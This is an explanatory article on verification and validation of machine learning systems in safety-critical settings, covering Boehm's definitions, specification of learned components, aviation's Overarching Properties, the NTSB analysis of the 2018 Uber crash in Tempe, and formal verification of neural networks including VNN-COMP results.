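# Verification and validation of machine learning systems in safety-critical settings

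## What verification and validation mean

Engineers verify and validate a system before they rely on it. Verification is checking that the system meets its specification, which is a statement of what it must and must not do, exact enough to check against. Validation is checking that the system and its specification serve the real need in the conditions of use. Verification and validation (V&V) are standard practice in aviation, spaceflight and software. They are harder to apply to machine learning, where a system gets its behaviour from data.

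Verification and validation matter most in safety-critical systems. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report from the National Academies, the main scientific advisory body in the United States, defines these as systems whose failure can harm users, the public or the environment. Examples include flight controls, radiation therapy machines and emergency shutdown systems in nuclear reactors. No such system is perfectly safe, so engineers call one safe when its risk falls below the level that society tolerates for that use. Risk combines how often a harm occurs with how severe it is. The tolerable level is different for an airliner than for the same aircraft in military service.

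### Boehm's two questions

The best-known version of the distinction between verification and validation comes from the software engineer Barry Boehm. To verify is to ask "Am I building the product right?" and to validate is to ask "Am I building the right product?" This wording is from *Requirements Verification and Validation* (2010), a set of UC Irvine lecture slides that draws on a 1984 paper by Boehm.

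A thermostat's specification might require it to switch the heater on within 30 seconds when the air falls below 18°C, and off within 30 seconds when the air rises above 21°C. An engineer puts it in a test chamber, moves the temperature past both limits a few hundred times and times the switch. Every response comes within 30 seconds, so the thermostat passes verification. A contractor then fits it in a hospital ward for premature babies, which has to stay near 25°C. The thermostat still meets its specification, but the babies get cold, so it fails validation for the ward. More hours in the test chamber would not have revealed the fault, because the fault is in the limits of 18°C and 21°C, which somebody chose for a living room. A thermostat with the right limits for the ward but a relay that sticks would fail verification instead.

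Real projects have failed in the same way as the thermostat. Boehm (1979), in *Software Engineering*, described an order-processing system whose programmers did "a beautiful job" of structured programming from a badly chosen starting point. The system was slower, more error-prone and more frustrating to use than the manual one before it. Another well-structured program could not keep up with its users' actual workload. Boehm concluded that engineers do not meet their full responsibility just by turning an arbitrary specification into a correct program.

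Aviation has more systematic evidence of the same split than one practitioner's anecdotes. In *Safety Issues and Shortcomings With Requirements Definition, Validation, and Verification Processes*, a Boeing study for the US Federal Aviation Administration, DeSalvo and Fogarty (2016) examined eight scenarios and asked experts what caused errors in aircraft electronics. One of the four root causes they identified was incomplete, incorrect or missing requirements, and another was incorrect implementation of correct requirements. The other two were poor analysis of what a change would affect and poor planning. Eight scenarios are too few to tell whether faulty requirements or faulty implementation is more common.

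Verification also needs a specification that someone can check. Boehm quotes an uncheckable one from a 1961 paper by W. A. Hosier: "The program shall satisfactorily process all input traffic presented to it." Nobody can test this the way they could test the thermostat's 30-second requirement, because it doesn't define "satisfactorily."

### Rival uses of "validation"

The terms are not always used as Boehm's slogan suggests. His own formal definitions of 1984, which the UC Irvine slides reproduce, do not quite fit it. They define verification as checking that the products of each phase of development fulfil the requirements from the previous phase, and validation as evaluating the finished software for compliance with its requirements. Read literally, the thermostat would also pass validation under that definition, since 18 and 21 are its requirements. The US Department of Energy's glossary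 entry *Verification and Validation* treats the two as a single process that runs from checking the requirements to checking the final system.

In aviation, validation means checking the requirements themselves. Under DO-254, the standard for electronic hardware in aircraft, engineers determine that the requirements are "the correct requirements and that they are complete", as Siemens quotes it. They can do this on paper, before any hardware exists. For example, the UC Irvine slides include a sample requirement that a train's doors lock once the train reaches one mile per hour and open once its speed is zero. A controller that met this requirement would open the doors when the train stopped at a red signal in a tunnel, so the requirement is incorrect. It is also incomplete, because it doesn't cover a train moving at half a mile per hour.

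DO-254 narrows validation further by requiring it only for derived requirements, according to Fulton and Vandermolen in *Validation*. Broadly, these are requirements that designers add during development. Suppose the thermostat's designer decides that the heater must stay off for three minutes between cycles to protect the boiler. Nobody on the ward asked for that, so someone has to check that the delay is acceptable there.

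Software and systems engineers usually use "validation" to mean testing the finished product against its users' needs. NASA's *Product Validation*, a chapter of the agency's systems engineering handbook, describes verification as showing that the product meets every "shall" statement in the specification. Validation then shows that the product works as users expect in the setting where they will use it, and future operators should do the testing where possible. For example, if pilots must be able to read the controls in low light, a pilot flies tasks in a dim cockpit mock-up. NASA warns that some systems pass verification but fail validation, and attributes this largely to a poor early description of how people would operate the system. The IEEE software standard (2004) likewise covers both conformity to requirements and fitness for the intended use.

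Banks use "validation" more broadly, to mean a review of a model, such as a formula that estimates the chance that a borrower will default. The review covers both of Boehm's questions, since reviewers check whether the design suits its purpose and whether the calculations are correct.

In machine learning, a "validation set" is data that developers hold back from training and use to compare versions of a model while they are still tuning it. This use of "validation" has little to do with the other senses of the word. A developer who tells a hospital that a model "did well in validation" may mean only that it outperformed other versions of the same model on old cases, while the hospital thinks the model was tried on a ward.

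Engineers who simulate physical systems have their own version of Boehm's pair. For them verification is solving the equations right, and validation is solving the right equations. Suppose an engineer models the ward's temperature *T* with

*C* d*T*/d*t* = *P* − *k*(*T* − *T*ₒ)

where *P* is the heater's power, *T*ₒ the temperature outside, *k* the rate at which the room loses heat for each degree of difference, and *C* the heat needed to warm the room by one degree. A computer solves this in small steps of time. With constant power and a constant outside temperature the equation also has an exact solution, a curve that levels off at *T*ₒ + *P*/*k*, so the engineer can verify the program by comparing its output with that curve and watching the gap shrink as the steps get shorter. To validate the model, the engineer needs a thermometer in the real ward. If nurses open the door every few minutes,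 the measured temperature will sit below the computed one however short the steps, because the equation has no term for the door.

NASA lists both badly formulated equations and too coarse a resolution in time or space as reasons a validation can go wrong. Bad formulation means the equations were wrong, while coarse resolution means they were not solved correctly. Both can produce the same mismatch with the thermometer readings, so it makes sense to check the numerical solution before concluding that the equations are wrong.

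On its own, "validation" is best reserved for the question of whether a system and its specification serve the real need, which covers both the aviation and NASA senses. The terms "bank validation" and "validation set" always need to be written in full.

### The V-shaped process

Engineers often draw the development of a safety-critical system as a letter V. The left arm runs down from the users' needs to the system's requirements, its design, and the detailed design of each part. At the bottom, programmers write the code and manufacturers build the parts. Going up the right arm, engineers test each part alone, then the parts joined together, then the whole system, and finally the users try the finished system where they will work with it. Each step on the right is a check against the step at the same height on the left. For example, engineers test a part against its detailed design and the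 whole system against the system requirements.

Most of the right arm therefore checks whether the engineers built the product right, since each test compares something built with a written specification. The exception is the top step, where nurses run the thermostat for a week and compare the room with the babies' needs to find out whether it is the right product. Engineers should already have asked that question on the left arm, each time they turned a need into a requirement, which is where the aviation kind of validation belongs.

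Errors in requirements are easier to fix when they are found early. A nurse who saw "18°C" on the first page of the specification could have corrected it with a phone call, whereas finding the same error after installation means new hardware. The National Academies and NASA both give this as a reason to look for errors as early as possible. But Boehm reported that requirements changed by 25% during development on the average project at one IBM software organisation, so a single check at the top of the left arm would not have been enough.

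A learned component disrupts the V-model at the bottom of the V, where training replaces programming. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has therefore worked with a W-shaped adaptation of the process.

### Training, testing and generalisation

A learned system contains at least one component whose behaviour comes from training on data. A very small one is enough to introduce the terms. An office manager wants the heating to drop when a room is empty, and a developer builds a classifier, which is a model that sorts inputs into categories. Its inputs are the carbon dioxide in the air, *c*, in hundreds of parts per million, and the noise level, *n*, in decibels. The classifier computes a score

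*s* = *w*₁*c* + *w*₂*n* + *b*

and outputs "occupied" if the score is above zero and "empty" otherwise. The numbers *w*₁, *w*₂ and *b* are its parameters. The developer does not choose them. Instead the developer collects 1,000 pairs of readings, labels each with the truth, and gives 700 of them to a training program as the training set. The program starts from arbitrary parameters and computes a loss, a number that measures how wrong the outputs are on the training set. It then nudges each parameter in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many times. Suppose it stops at *w*₁ = 0.8, *w*₂ = 0.1 and *b* = −9. A room at 900 parts per million and 45 decibels then scores 2.7, "occupied". A room at 450 and 30 scores −2.4, "empty". Deep neural networks, the models behind most current AI, train in broadly the same way with millions or billions of parameters.

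Another 150 readings serve as the validation set. The developer trains ten versions of the classifier with different settings and keeps the one that makes the fewest errors on these readings. That error count tends to understate the error rate on new readings, because even if all ten versions were equally good, the developer would pick the one that happened to do best on this set. The developer therefore doesn't use the last 150 readings, the test set, until the choice is final. If the chosen classifier gets 6 of them wrong, the developer can estimate an error rate of 4% on new readings.

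Generalisation is performance on inputs from outside the training set, and the test set measures it only for inputs that resemble the test set. Suppose all 1,000 readings came from January, with the windows shut. In May somebody opens a window and sits typing, and the readings are 500 parts per million and 40 decibels. The score is −1.0, so the system turns down the heating in an occupied room. The National Academies make the same point about image models, where even zero loss on the training data does not guarantee good performance on new images after deployment. Mathematical bounds on the loss exist, but they rest on assumptions that do not hold in practice.

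### Why learned systems cause trouble

The high-level definitions of verification and validation do not change for machine learning systems. Pullum's *Verification and Validation of Systems in Which AI is a Key Element* keeps them as they are and treats the learned part as one more subsystem. However, engineers have difficulty applying these definitions.

A learned system's behaviour follows from numbers set by a training program, so a reviewer has no written rule to check. In an ordinary thermostat, a programmer writes the line that switches the heater on below 18°C, and a reviewer can compare that line with the requirement. The classification of 500 parts per million and 40 decibels as "empty" came instead from three learned parameters. With so few, a reader can still work out where "occupied" begins. The National Academies report that engineers cannot inspect the internals of a network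 with millions of parameters to find its gaps and errors. Their example is AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. No line of its code was faulty, but it labelled a picture of a school bus as an ostrich after a change to the pixels too slight for the human eye.

A learned component often has no complete written requirements. In a 2019 survey by Ishikawa and Yoshioka, cited by Pullum, engineers said one of their main difficulties was that they could not define the right output for each input. EASA (2026) similarly observes that aviation engineers may struggle to describe a learned system's behaviour fully by passing requirements down from the system to its parts, the process that makes up the left arm of the V. Without a full description, they have little except examples to verify the component against.

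The behaviour also depends on data. EASA holds that a machine-learning model's behaviour cannot be separated from the data and learning process behind it. A reviewer of the office classifier therefore has to ask which rooms the readings came from, in which months, and who labelled them. Pullum notes that developers have no strong guarantee of when a data set is large enough, and that a large one can still miss some conditions of use. The National Academies explain that for camera images even the idea of coverage is unclear, because every image is far from every other when compared pixel by pixel, and because many projects reuse data gathered for another purpose.

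Collecting more data helps, but retraining on it changes the system. If the developer adds readings from May and trains the classifier again, all three parameters can change, and it may misclassify some rooms that the January version got right. The 4% error rate applies only to the old classifier, even though the code hasn't changed.

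## Specifying what a learned system should do

A common argument is that nobody can fully verify a learned system, because verification needs a specification and developers choose machine learning for tasks that nobody can specify, such as recognising a pedestrian. If both premises are true, a developer could test a pedestrian detector for years without verifying it in the way that an engineer verifies that a thermostat responds within 30 seconds.

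Verifying a system means checking it against a specification, but the specification does not have to be complete. An engineer who knows only that a thermostat must never heat a room above 30°C can still verify that requirement. Without a full specification, engineers can therefore verify a system partially but not fully.

Perception is hard to specify in terms of the data the software receives. A developer can easily write that a car must detect every pedestrian within 50 metres, but a camera image reaches the software as a grid of perhaps two million numbers, and nobody has a rule for which grids show a pedestrian. The National Academies raise the same problem about specifying that an image contains a car. People can judge whether the detector got a particular image right, but their judgements don't cover images that nobody has looked at.

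Some other learned systems do have a specification. A developer might train a network to keep a drone level because the right motor commands are hard to work out in gusty wind, but the requirement to stay within five degrees of level is easy to write and measure. Developers also train networks to imitate a calculation they already have, because the network is smaller or faster. The argument is therefore much stronger for a pedestrian detector than for a drone controller, and even for the detector it rules out only complete verification.

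### Specifying part of the behaviour

One reply is to specify a property that the right answers must have, without specifying the answers. The most studied property is robustness, which means that small changes to an input do not change the output. For a classifier *f* and an input *x*, it requires that

*f*(*x*′) = *f*(*x*) for every *x*′ within a distance *ε* of *x*

where the developer chooses *ε*. Proving this for a large network takes special methods, but arithmetic is enough for the office classifier, whose score is 0.8*c* + 0.1*n* − 9. A change of up to 50 parts per million of carbon dioxide and 2 decibels of noise moves the score by at most 0.6. The room at 900 parts per million and 45 decibels scores 2.7, so it stays "occupied" under every such change. The room in May, with the window open and somebody typing, scores −1.0, so it stays "empty" under every such change. The classifier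 is robust in both rooms and wrong in one of them.

Monotonicity, another partial specification, requires that raising a given input never moves the output in the wrong direction. For the office classifier, more carbon dioxide or more noise should never change "occupied" to "empty". The classifier always meets this requirement because its weights, 0.8 and 0.1, are both positive, but it still turns the heating down while someone is in the room typing. The two properties rule out certain kinds of error, but a classifier can have both and still be wrong about an ordinary room.

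For cameras, robustness also leaves out many changes that matter on a road. The National Academies point out that simple image perturbations often cannot describe real changes, such as those in the weather. Fog alters most pixels at once, by far more than the small *ε* in a typical proof.

A second reply applies where engineers have an exact reference function. Daw and Holloway (2025), in *From Skepticism to Understanding*, mention an aircraft collision-avoidance network that imitates a validated table. The table serves as the network's specification, so engineers can compare their outputs, though this approach still depends on someone validating the table.

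Engineers can also put the requirement on the whole system instead of the learned component. For example, they could require that the heating controller never let an office fall below 16°C, whatever the classifier outputs. A few lines of ordinary code enforce this limit, and an engineer can verify them as they would any other thermostat. If the classifier wrongly outputs "empty", the office may get uncomfortably cold, but the pipes won't freeze. Similarly, the National Academies suggest that a car whose vision system cannot identify an object 100 metres ahead should slow down and move closer until it can, a rule that engineers can write without defining "pedestrian".

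Whole-system limits are probably the most useful of these replies for safety, but they depend on sensors. The heating limit needs only a working thermometer, while the car has to detect that something is there and predict where it will go, and it may need learned components for both.

### Labelled data as a specification

The remaining reply is that a learned component does have a specification, namely its labelled data. The National Academies take this view, but add that such a specification will always be incomplete because nobody can collect every combination of camera image and lidar reading (lidar measures distance with laser light). Between the examples, safety depends on an assumption of smoothness, meaning that an input between two examples should get an output between their labels. This is reasonable for the office classifier, where a room at 700 parts per million is between rooms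 at 600 and 800. It is harder to apply to images, because the pixel-by-pixel midpoint between a photograph of a pedestrian and one of an empty road shows a half-transparent figure that no camera would record.

Developers can at least write requirements for the data. The National Academies recommend dividing the conditions of use into scenarios, such as a right turn across a pedestrian crossing, and stating how much data each scenario needs and what must vary in it, such as the weather or the size and speed of other vehicles. A reviewer can check whether the data meet these requirements by counting. The National Academies also suggest that several teams write the requirements independently, and treat agreement between the teams as a sign that the requirements are valid. Agreement is weak evidence if the teams all overlook the same conditions, as they might if all of them learned to drive in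 the same city.

It makes more sense to treat labelled data as a record of what people want from the system than as the specification itself. The record can be wrong or incomplete in several ways. A developer who finds a pedestrian labelled as a lamp post corrects the label, which means comparing the data with some other standard. If the data were the specification, the wrong label would be part of it, and a detector that reproduced the mistake would be correct, which no developer accepts.

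Annotators label an image by drawing a box around each object and giving it a class. The National Academies list missing boxes, badly placed boxes and wrong classes as errors that can damage a detector. Consistent mistakes are harder to notice than random ones. If annotators always skip people who are half hidden behind parked cars, they will skip them in the test set too, and a detector that ignores those people will get a high score.

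Other labels record a proxy, something easier to measure than what the developer cares about. Suppose the office developer had taken the labels from the room-booking calendar instead of looking into each room. A booked room where nobody turned up would count as "occupied", and a room where somebody was working without a booking would count as "empty". An error rate of 4% would then mean that the system disagreed with the calendar in 4% of cases.

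Correctly labeled examples may not specify which features should determine the answer. The National Academies describe a system for telling bears from dogs that treated snow in the background as evidence of a bear. It could have learned this even if every label was correct, because "bear" and "animal in snow" fit the same pictures. Testers can look for such shortcuts by changing the backgrounds, but they first have to suspect that the background matters.

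Rare cases may be absent or scarce in the training examples. Learning methods tend to make more mistakes on these cases because getting them right does little to reduce the average loss. Labels also don't record how bad each mistake would be, so a plain average counts a missed pedestrian the same as a missed litter bin. Developers can give some errors more weight, but someone has to choose the weights, and that choice is a requirement that the examples did not contain.

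### The Overarching Properties

Aviation engineers have tried to state what any product must satisfy before it goes on an aircraft, whether or not it learned its behaviour from data. The work began at a workshop that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) held in December 2015. Holloway (2019), in *Understanding the Overarching Properties*, a NASA technical memorandum, sets out the three properties that resulted:

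- **Intent:** the written record of what the product should do is correct and complete, compared with what the stakeholders want. This includes whatever regulations and the safety assessment demand.
- **Correctness:** the product does what the record requires in all foreseeable operating conditions, including abnormal ones.
- **Innocuity:** any part of the product that the record does not require has no unacceptable effect on safety.

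The working group avoided the words "requirements", "validation" and "verification" because readers would have brought their own definitions. But Holloway's informal versions of the first two properties, "you specify the right system" and "you build the system right", are close to Boehm's two questions. So Intent corresponds to validation, though not exactly, and Correctness to verification. Intent compares a record with the needs stakeholders have expressed, which is closer to the aviation practice of checking requirements than to NASA's practice of trying the product with its users.

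The properties also depend on stakeholders knowing enough to express the behaviour they want, an assumption that applicants have to state but not justify. For a pedestrian detector, this assumption leaves out much of the difficulty in the second premise.

Innocuity has no counterpart in Boehm's pair. Suppose a thermostat maker reuses a circuit board with a holiday mode that the hospital ward never asked for. An engineer can find the code for holiday mode and either remove it or show that it can't switch off the heating. A trained network has no such separate part, because all of its parameters may contribute to an output and none of them belongs to a particular requirement. AlexNet labelled a slightly altered school bus as an ostrich, and an engineer could not have removed that unwanted extra behaviour by finding and deleting the part responsible.

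To show innocuity for a network, an engineer would have to argue about its outputs on every input it might receive. Daw and Holloway note that these inputs are often unbounded, so the argument has to cover how the system stays safe on inputs outside the tested range. Innocuity is easier to show when the rest of the system limits the harm a wrong output can cause. One of their case studies is a network that estimates the health of a battery in an aircraft's backup power supply. The engineers established innocuity but could not fully demonstrate intent or correctness, because their data did not fully represent real conditions. The project treated battery monitoring as a low-criticality function, which probably made innocuity the easiest of the three properties to establish.

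*White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) judges the properties too abstract to be sufficient on their own for certifying a product, and proposes refining them into a more specific set for machine learning. Daw and Holloway reply that the abstraction is useful for new technologies, where engineers and regulators have not yet agreed on detailed objectives. The battery monitor gives some support to both views, because the properties helped the engineers identify what they had not shown but did not supply the missing evidence. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026), by Paul, Prince and colleagues, takes up a harder case, a system that helps align an aircraft with the runway and whose failure could be catastrophic.

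### The Tempe crash

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber test vehicle, a modified Volvo, struck and killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across a road away from any crosswalk. The car was driving itself with a human operator in the driver's seat. Uber had mapped the route, the road was dry, and Uber's operating conditions allowed night driving. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, used the car's data to reconstruct the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

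| Seconds before impact | Classification of the woman | Predicted path | Avoiding action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
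| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Detects an emergency and withholds braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |

The software predicted an object's path from its past positions and from a goal that depended on its class. A vehicle's usual goal, for example, was to continue along its lane. Every time the classification changed, the software discarded the past positions, so it repeatedly treated the woman as a new object. Objects in the class "other" had no goal, and the software treated them as stationary.

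The software also assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could still use a pedestrian's observed speed to predict that they would cross, but only if it kept classifying them as a pedestrian, and it never classified this woman as one. The NTSB concluded that the design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians".

The missing goal was a failure of validation, because the software followed its design but the design did not suit streets where people cross between junctions. Uber had the information to correct this. It trained its operators to watch for jaywalkers, the operators told investigators that they had encountered some on the road, and Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times. The argument that learned systems lack specifications does not explain the omission, because "people may cross anywhere" is easy to write without defining a pedestrian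 in pixels.

The braking rules were also a failure of validation. Uber worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason, so when avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, the software waited one second to recheck the hazard and give the operator time to take over. It then braked hard only if this would prevent the collision, not if it would only reduce the impact. The software worked as designed, and the car hit the woman at 39 miles per hour. The NTSB accepted that a brief delay may be reasonable in a system under development, but found that not braking hard when a crash was unavoidable made the tests more dangerous. An innocuity check would not have caught these rules, because they were part of the intended behaviour and so belonged under Intent.

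Uber had also removed a limit on the whole system's behaviour by switching off the Volvo's automatic emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians, whenever its own software was driving. It did this because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not rank competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. Its emergency braking avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed to under 10 miles per hour in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, but Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, found on a closed course that a standard car avoided a dummy with a bicycle or slowed significantly before hitting it.

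The wrong classifications are harder to categorise as a failure of verification or validation, because the answer depends on the specification. If it required the software to recognise every pedestrian, the software violated it, which is a verification failure. If it set only an average accuracy, the software could have missed this woman and still met it. If the specification was the training data, the answer depends on whether the data included people pushing bicycles across dark roads, and on how annotators labelled them. A detector that matched data without such people would pass verification, and the fault would lie in the choice of data, which is a matter for validation.

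The same problem arises with ordinary design decisions, such as discarding the positions. If a higher-level requirement was to predict the path of every moving object, the designers failed to meet it, and checking the design against it should have exposed the fault. If there was no such requirement, the fault was in the specification.

The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause of the crash, and Uber's inadequate risk assessment and oversight among the contributing factors. She was looking down towards her phone until about one second before impact, and an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to start braking. She broke Uber's written rule against using phones, and Uber rarely reviewed the cabin videos that would have shown it. Checking those videos would have been a kind of verification. But Uber had also cut the number of operators per car from two to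 one five months before the crash, so its design relied on one person to stay alert while watching a system that usually worked. The NTSB concluded from research that people are very poor at this task, so the operator's role needed validation as much as the software did.

After the crash, Uber changed the software to include crossing outside a crosswalk among pedestrians' possible goals and to keep an object's past positions when the software reclassified it. Uber then ran the sensor data from the crash through the revised software. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber found that the revised software would have recognised the woman 88 metres away and started braking more than four seconds before the actual impact. This is good evidence that the changes together fixed the problem in this crash, but one replay cannot show which other kinds of behaviour the specification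 still left out.

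## Proving properties of a neural network

Uber's replay of the Tempe crash tested its revised software on a single sequence of events. A proof can cover infinitely many inputs at once. Neural network verification means proving that, for every input in a chosen set, a network's output stays in an allowed set. For a network *N*, an input set *X* and an allowed set *Y*, the property to prove is

*N*(*x*) ∈ *Y* for every *x* in *X*

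Robustness can be stated as a requirement that every input in a set *X* produces an output in a set *Y*. *X* contains every image within a distance *ε* of a given photograph, and *Y* contains every output that gives the photograph's class the highest score. A limit on a controller can be stated the same way, for example that a motor command never exceeds 3 volts while a drone tilts by less than 5 degrees.

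The office classifier needed only a line of arithmetic, because its score is a weighted sum of its inputs. Deep networks also pass their weighted sums through non-linear units. The most studied is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise:

ReLU(*z*) = max(0, *z*)

A ReLU is active when its input is positive and inactive otherwise. If the set of active units were known, the whole network would reduce to a weighted sum.

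### A worked proof

Take a network with two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, which both lie between −1 and 1:

*h*₁ = ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂)

*h*₂ = ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂)

*y* = *h*₁ + *h*₂

The task is to prove that *y* is at most 3. An engineer could try a thousand inputs without finding a larger value, but infinitely many inputs would remain untested.

Interval arithmetic, the method that needs the least computation, replaces each number with the range it can take. The sum *x*₁ + *x*₂ lies between −2 and 2, so *h*₁ lies between 0 and 2. The same bounds hold for *h*₂, so *y* is at most 4. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the property, because interval arithmetic does not account for both units depending on the same *x*₂. The units cannot both reach 2 at once, since *h*₁ does so only when *x*₂ is 1 and *h*₂ only when *x*₂ is −1.

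Splitting on whether each unit is active gives a tighter bound:

| *h*₁ | *h*₂ | Formula for *y* | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | Active | (*x*₁ + *x*₂) + (*x*₁ − *x*₂) = 2*x*₁ | 2 |
| Active | Inactive | *x*₁ + *x*₂ | 2 |
| Inactive | Active | *x*₁ − *x*₂ | 2 |
| Inactive | Inactive | 0 | 0 |

Every input falls into one of these four cases, so *y* never exceeds 2. No smaller bound holds, because *y* equals 2 when *x*₁ is 1 and *x*₂ is 0.

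Linear relaxation is a compromise between the two methods. It replaces the bent graph of a ReLU with straight lines that lie above and below it. When *z* is between −2 and 2, ReLU(*z*) is never more than *z*/2 + 1, so *h*₁ ≤ (*x*₁ + *x*₂)/2 + 1 and *h*₂ ≤ (*x*₁ − *x*₂)/2 + 1. Adding these cancels *x*₂ and leaves *y* ≤ *x*₁ + 2, which is at most 3. This bound is just tight enough to prove the property without splitting, but too loose to prove that *y* is at most 2.5, which is also true.

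Branch and bound splits only where the relaxation is too loose. To prove that *y* is at most 2.5, a verifier first splits on *h*₁. If *h*₁ is inactive, *y* equals *h*₂, which interval arithmetic bounds by 2, so this branch is finished. If *h*₁ is active, the relaxation still gives an upper bound of 3, so the verifier splits on *h*₂ and gets a bound of 2 in both cases. The proof takes three cases instead of four, but in a large network, finishing a branch early can remove a very large number of cases.

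*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) defines a verifier as sound if every property it reports as true is true, and complete if it reports every true property as true. All the methods above are sound, at least in exact arithmetic. Interval arithmetic and linear relaxation are incomplete, since neither can prove that *y* is at most 2.5. When an incomplete method fails, it returns "unknown", which does not mean that the network is faulty. Branch and bound is complete if it has enough time to split every unit. A search that tries many inputs and reports "true" if it finds no violation is complete but unsound. Unsoundness is the worse defect for safety because an unsound tool can approve a faulty network.

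### Why splitting grows exponentially

Each ReLU can double the number of cases, so a network with *n* ReLUs can have 2ⁿ cases. With 300 ReLUs, that is about 2 × 10⁹⁰, far too many to check one by one.

A cleverer method could avoid many of these cases, but probably not for every network. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) showed that finding an input that violates a property of a ReLU network is NP-complete, which means it is as hard as 3-SAT, a standard problem in logic. A 3-SAT problem is a list of clauses such as "*a* or *b* or *c*", and the question is whether some choice of true and false for the variables satisfies them all. A ReLU can check such a clause. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, ReLU(1 − *a* − *b* − *c*) is 0 when the clause holds and 1 when it does not. A verifier fast on every ReLU network would therefore be fast on every 3-SAT problem, but every known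 method for 3-SAT takes exponential time in the worst case.

Verification remains hard even when restricted to small or simple networks. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) proves that the problem is hard for networks with one layer. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) proves that it is also hard for networks with a single input between 0 and 1 and at most four units per layer, because these networks can have many layers.

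These results concern the hardest networks, and those that engineers want to verify may be easier. Each split narrows the ranges of other units, which often settles whether they are active. Katz and colleagues found that splitting on about 10% of the units often settled the rest.

### From Reluplex to the 2026 competition

Before Reluplex, dedicated tools could handle networks with only 10 to 20 hidden units. Katz and colleagues used Reluplex to prove properties of prototype aircraft collision avoidance networks with 300 hidden units each. Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for solving linear inequalities. It gives every unit a trial value, allows some values to break the ReLU rule temporarily, and repairs them one at a time. It splits the problem into cases for a unit only after repairing that unit five times. Reluplex solved all eight simple test questions within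 a four-hour limit, while the best of five general-purpose solvers solved three.

Some of the original proofs about these aircraft networks took days. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that three tools in the field's annual competition answered all 186 questions about the networks, with a limit of 116 seconds per question. The competition has grown quickly, from the eight teams reported by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* to 13 tools in 2026.

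Each question consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, and loses 150 for a wrong answer. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear relaxation with branch and bound on graphics processors. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Nearly a third of the questions were about very small sentence classifiers, and without them its rate was 91%. Its results varied widely between tasks:

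| Task | Parameters | Property | Questions | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying sentences for chatbot safety | 4,000 | One class throughout a region of encoded sentences | 1,080 | 100% |
| Predicting the remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000 to 262,000 | Robustness, monotonicity and output ranges | 62 | 100% |
| Setting power generation on a grid | 4,000 to 680,000 | Small violations at most of physical and safety limits | 69 | 99% |
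| Classifying images with small transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Robustness | 200 | 62% |
| Recognising traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.7 million | Robustness | 45 | 80% |
| Classifying images into 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | Robustness | 200 | 80% |
| Classifying images with VGGNet-16 | 138 million | Robustness | 18 | 100% |

A network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. VGGNet-16 has more than a thousand times as many parameters as the transformers, but in some of the questions about it only one pixel can change, which probably leaves most units fixed as active or inactive. A high solve rate also does not necessarily mean many proofs, because finding a counterexample counts as solving a question. All 36 traffic-sign questions that α,β-CROWN solved had counterexamples, and no tool proved any traffic-sign network robust around any of the chosen images.

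The rates do not apply to ordinary images either, because the designers of several benchmarks left out images that a simple method could verify. Kaulen ran a broader test on six image classifiers whose training had made them easier to verify. With 1,000 seconds per question, α,β-CROWN timed out on 5% of 60,000 robustness questions.

Verifiers are software and can have bugs. Ladner and colleagues recorded one incorrect result from α,β-CROWN, on a benchmark whose designers had hidden counterexamples to catch unsound tools. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, had 94 results that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample. Vibecheck, which came second, had none, although its developers had built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool. The absence of such results is good evidence that a verifier is sound, but does not prove it. The organisers eventually want each tool to output its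 proof so that a separate program can check it.

### Attempts on transformers

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, are harder to bound than plain ReLU networks. Their attention layers multiply quantities that each depend on the input, so fixing which units are active no longer turns the network into a weighted sum. The transformers in the competition had only two or three layers, and their designers had simplified them further to make verification feasible. α,β-CROWN proved robustness for 123 of the 200 images. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200, but some of these may be wrong. ACT had ten incorrect results or missing counterexamples on other benchmarks, and this benchmark might not reveal false proofs because the designers had removed most images with counterexamples.

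Language models add the problem of choosing the input set. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or parts of words) can receive about 10⁴⁷ sequences of ten tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) explains that a sound verifier that can only query the model may have to try every sequence in the worst case. Practical proofs therefore need a structured input set or must cover only part of the system.

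The chatbot benchmark in the competition uses the second approach. A language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, which a small network then classifies. The proof covers only the small network, and only for inputs inside a box that contains the lists for known paraphrases of a sentence. A paraphrase that nobody generated could fall outside the box.

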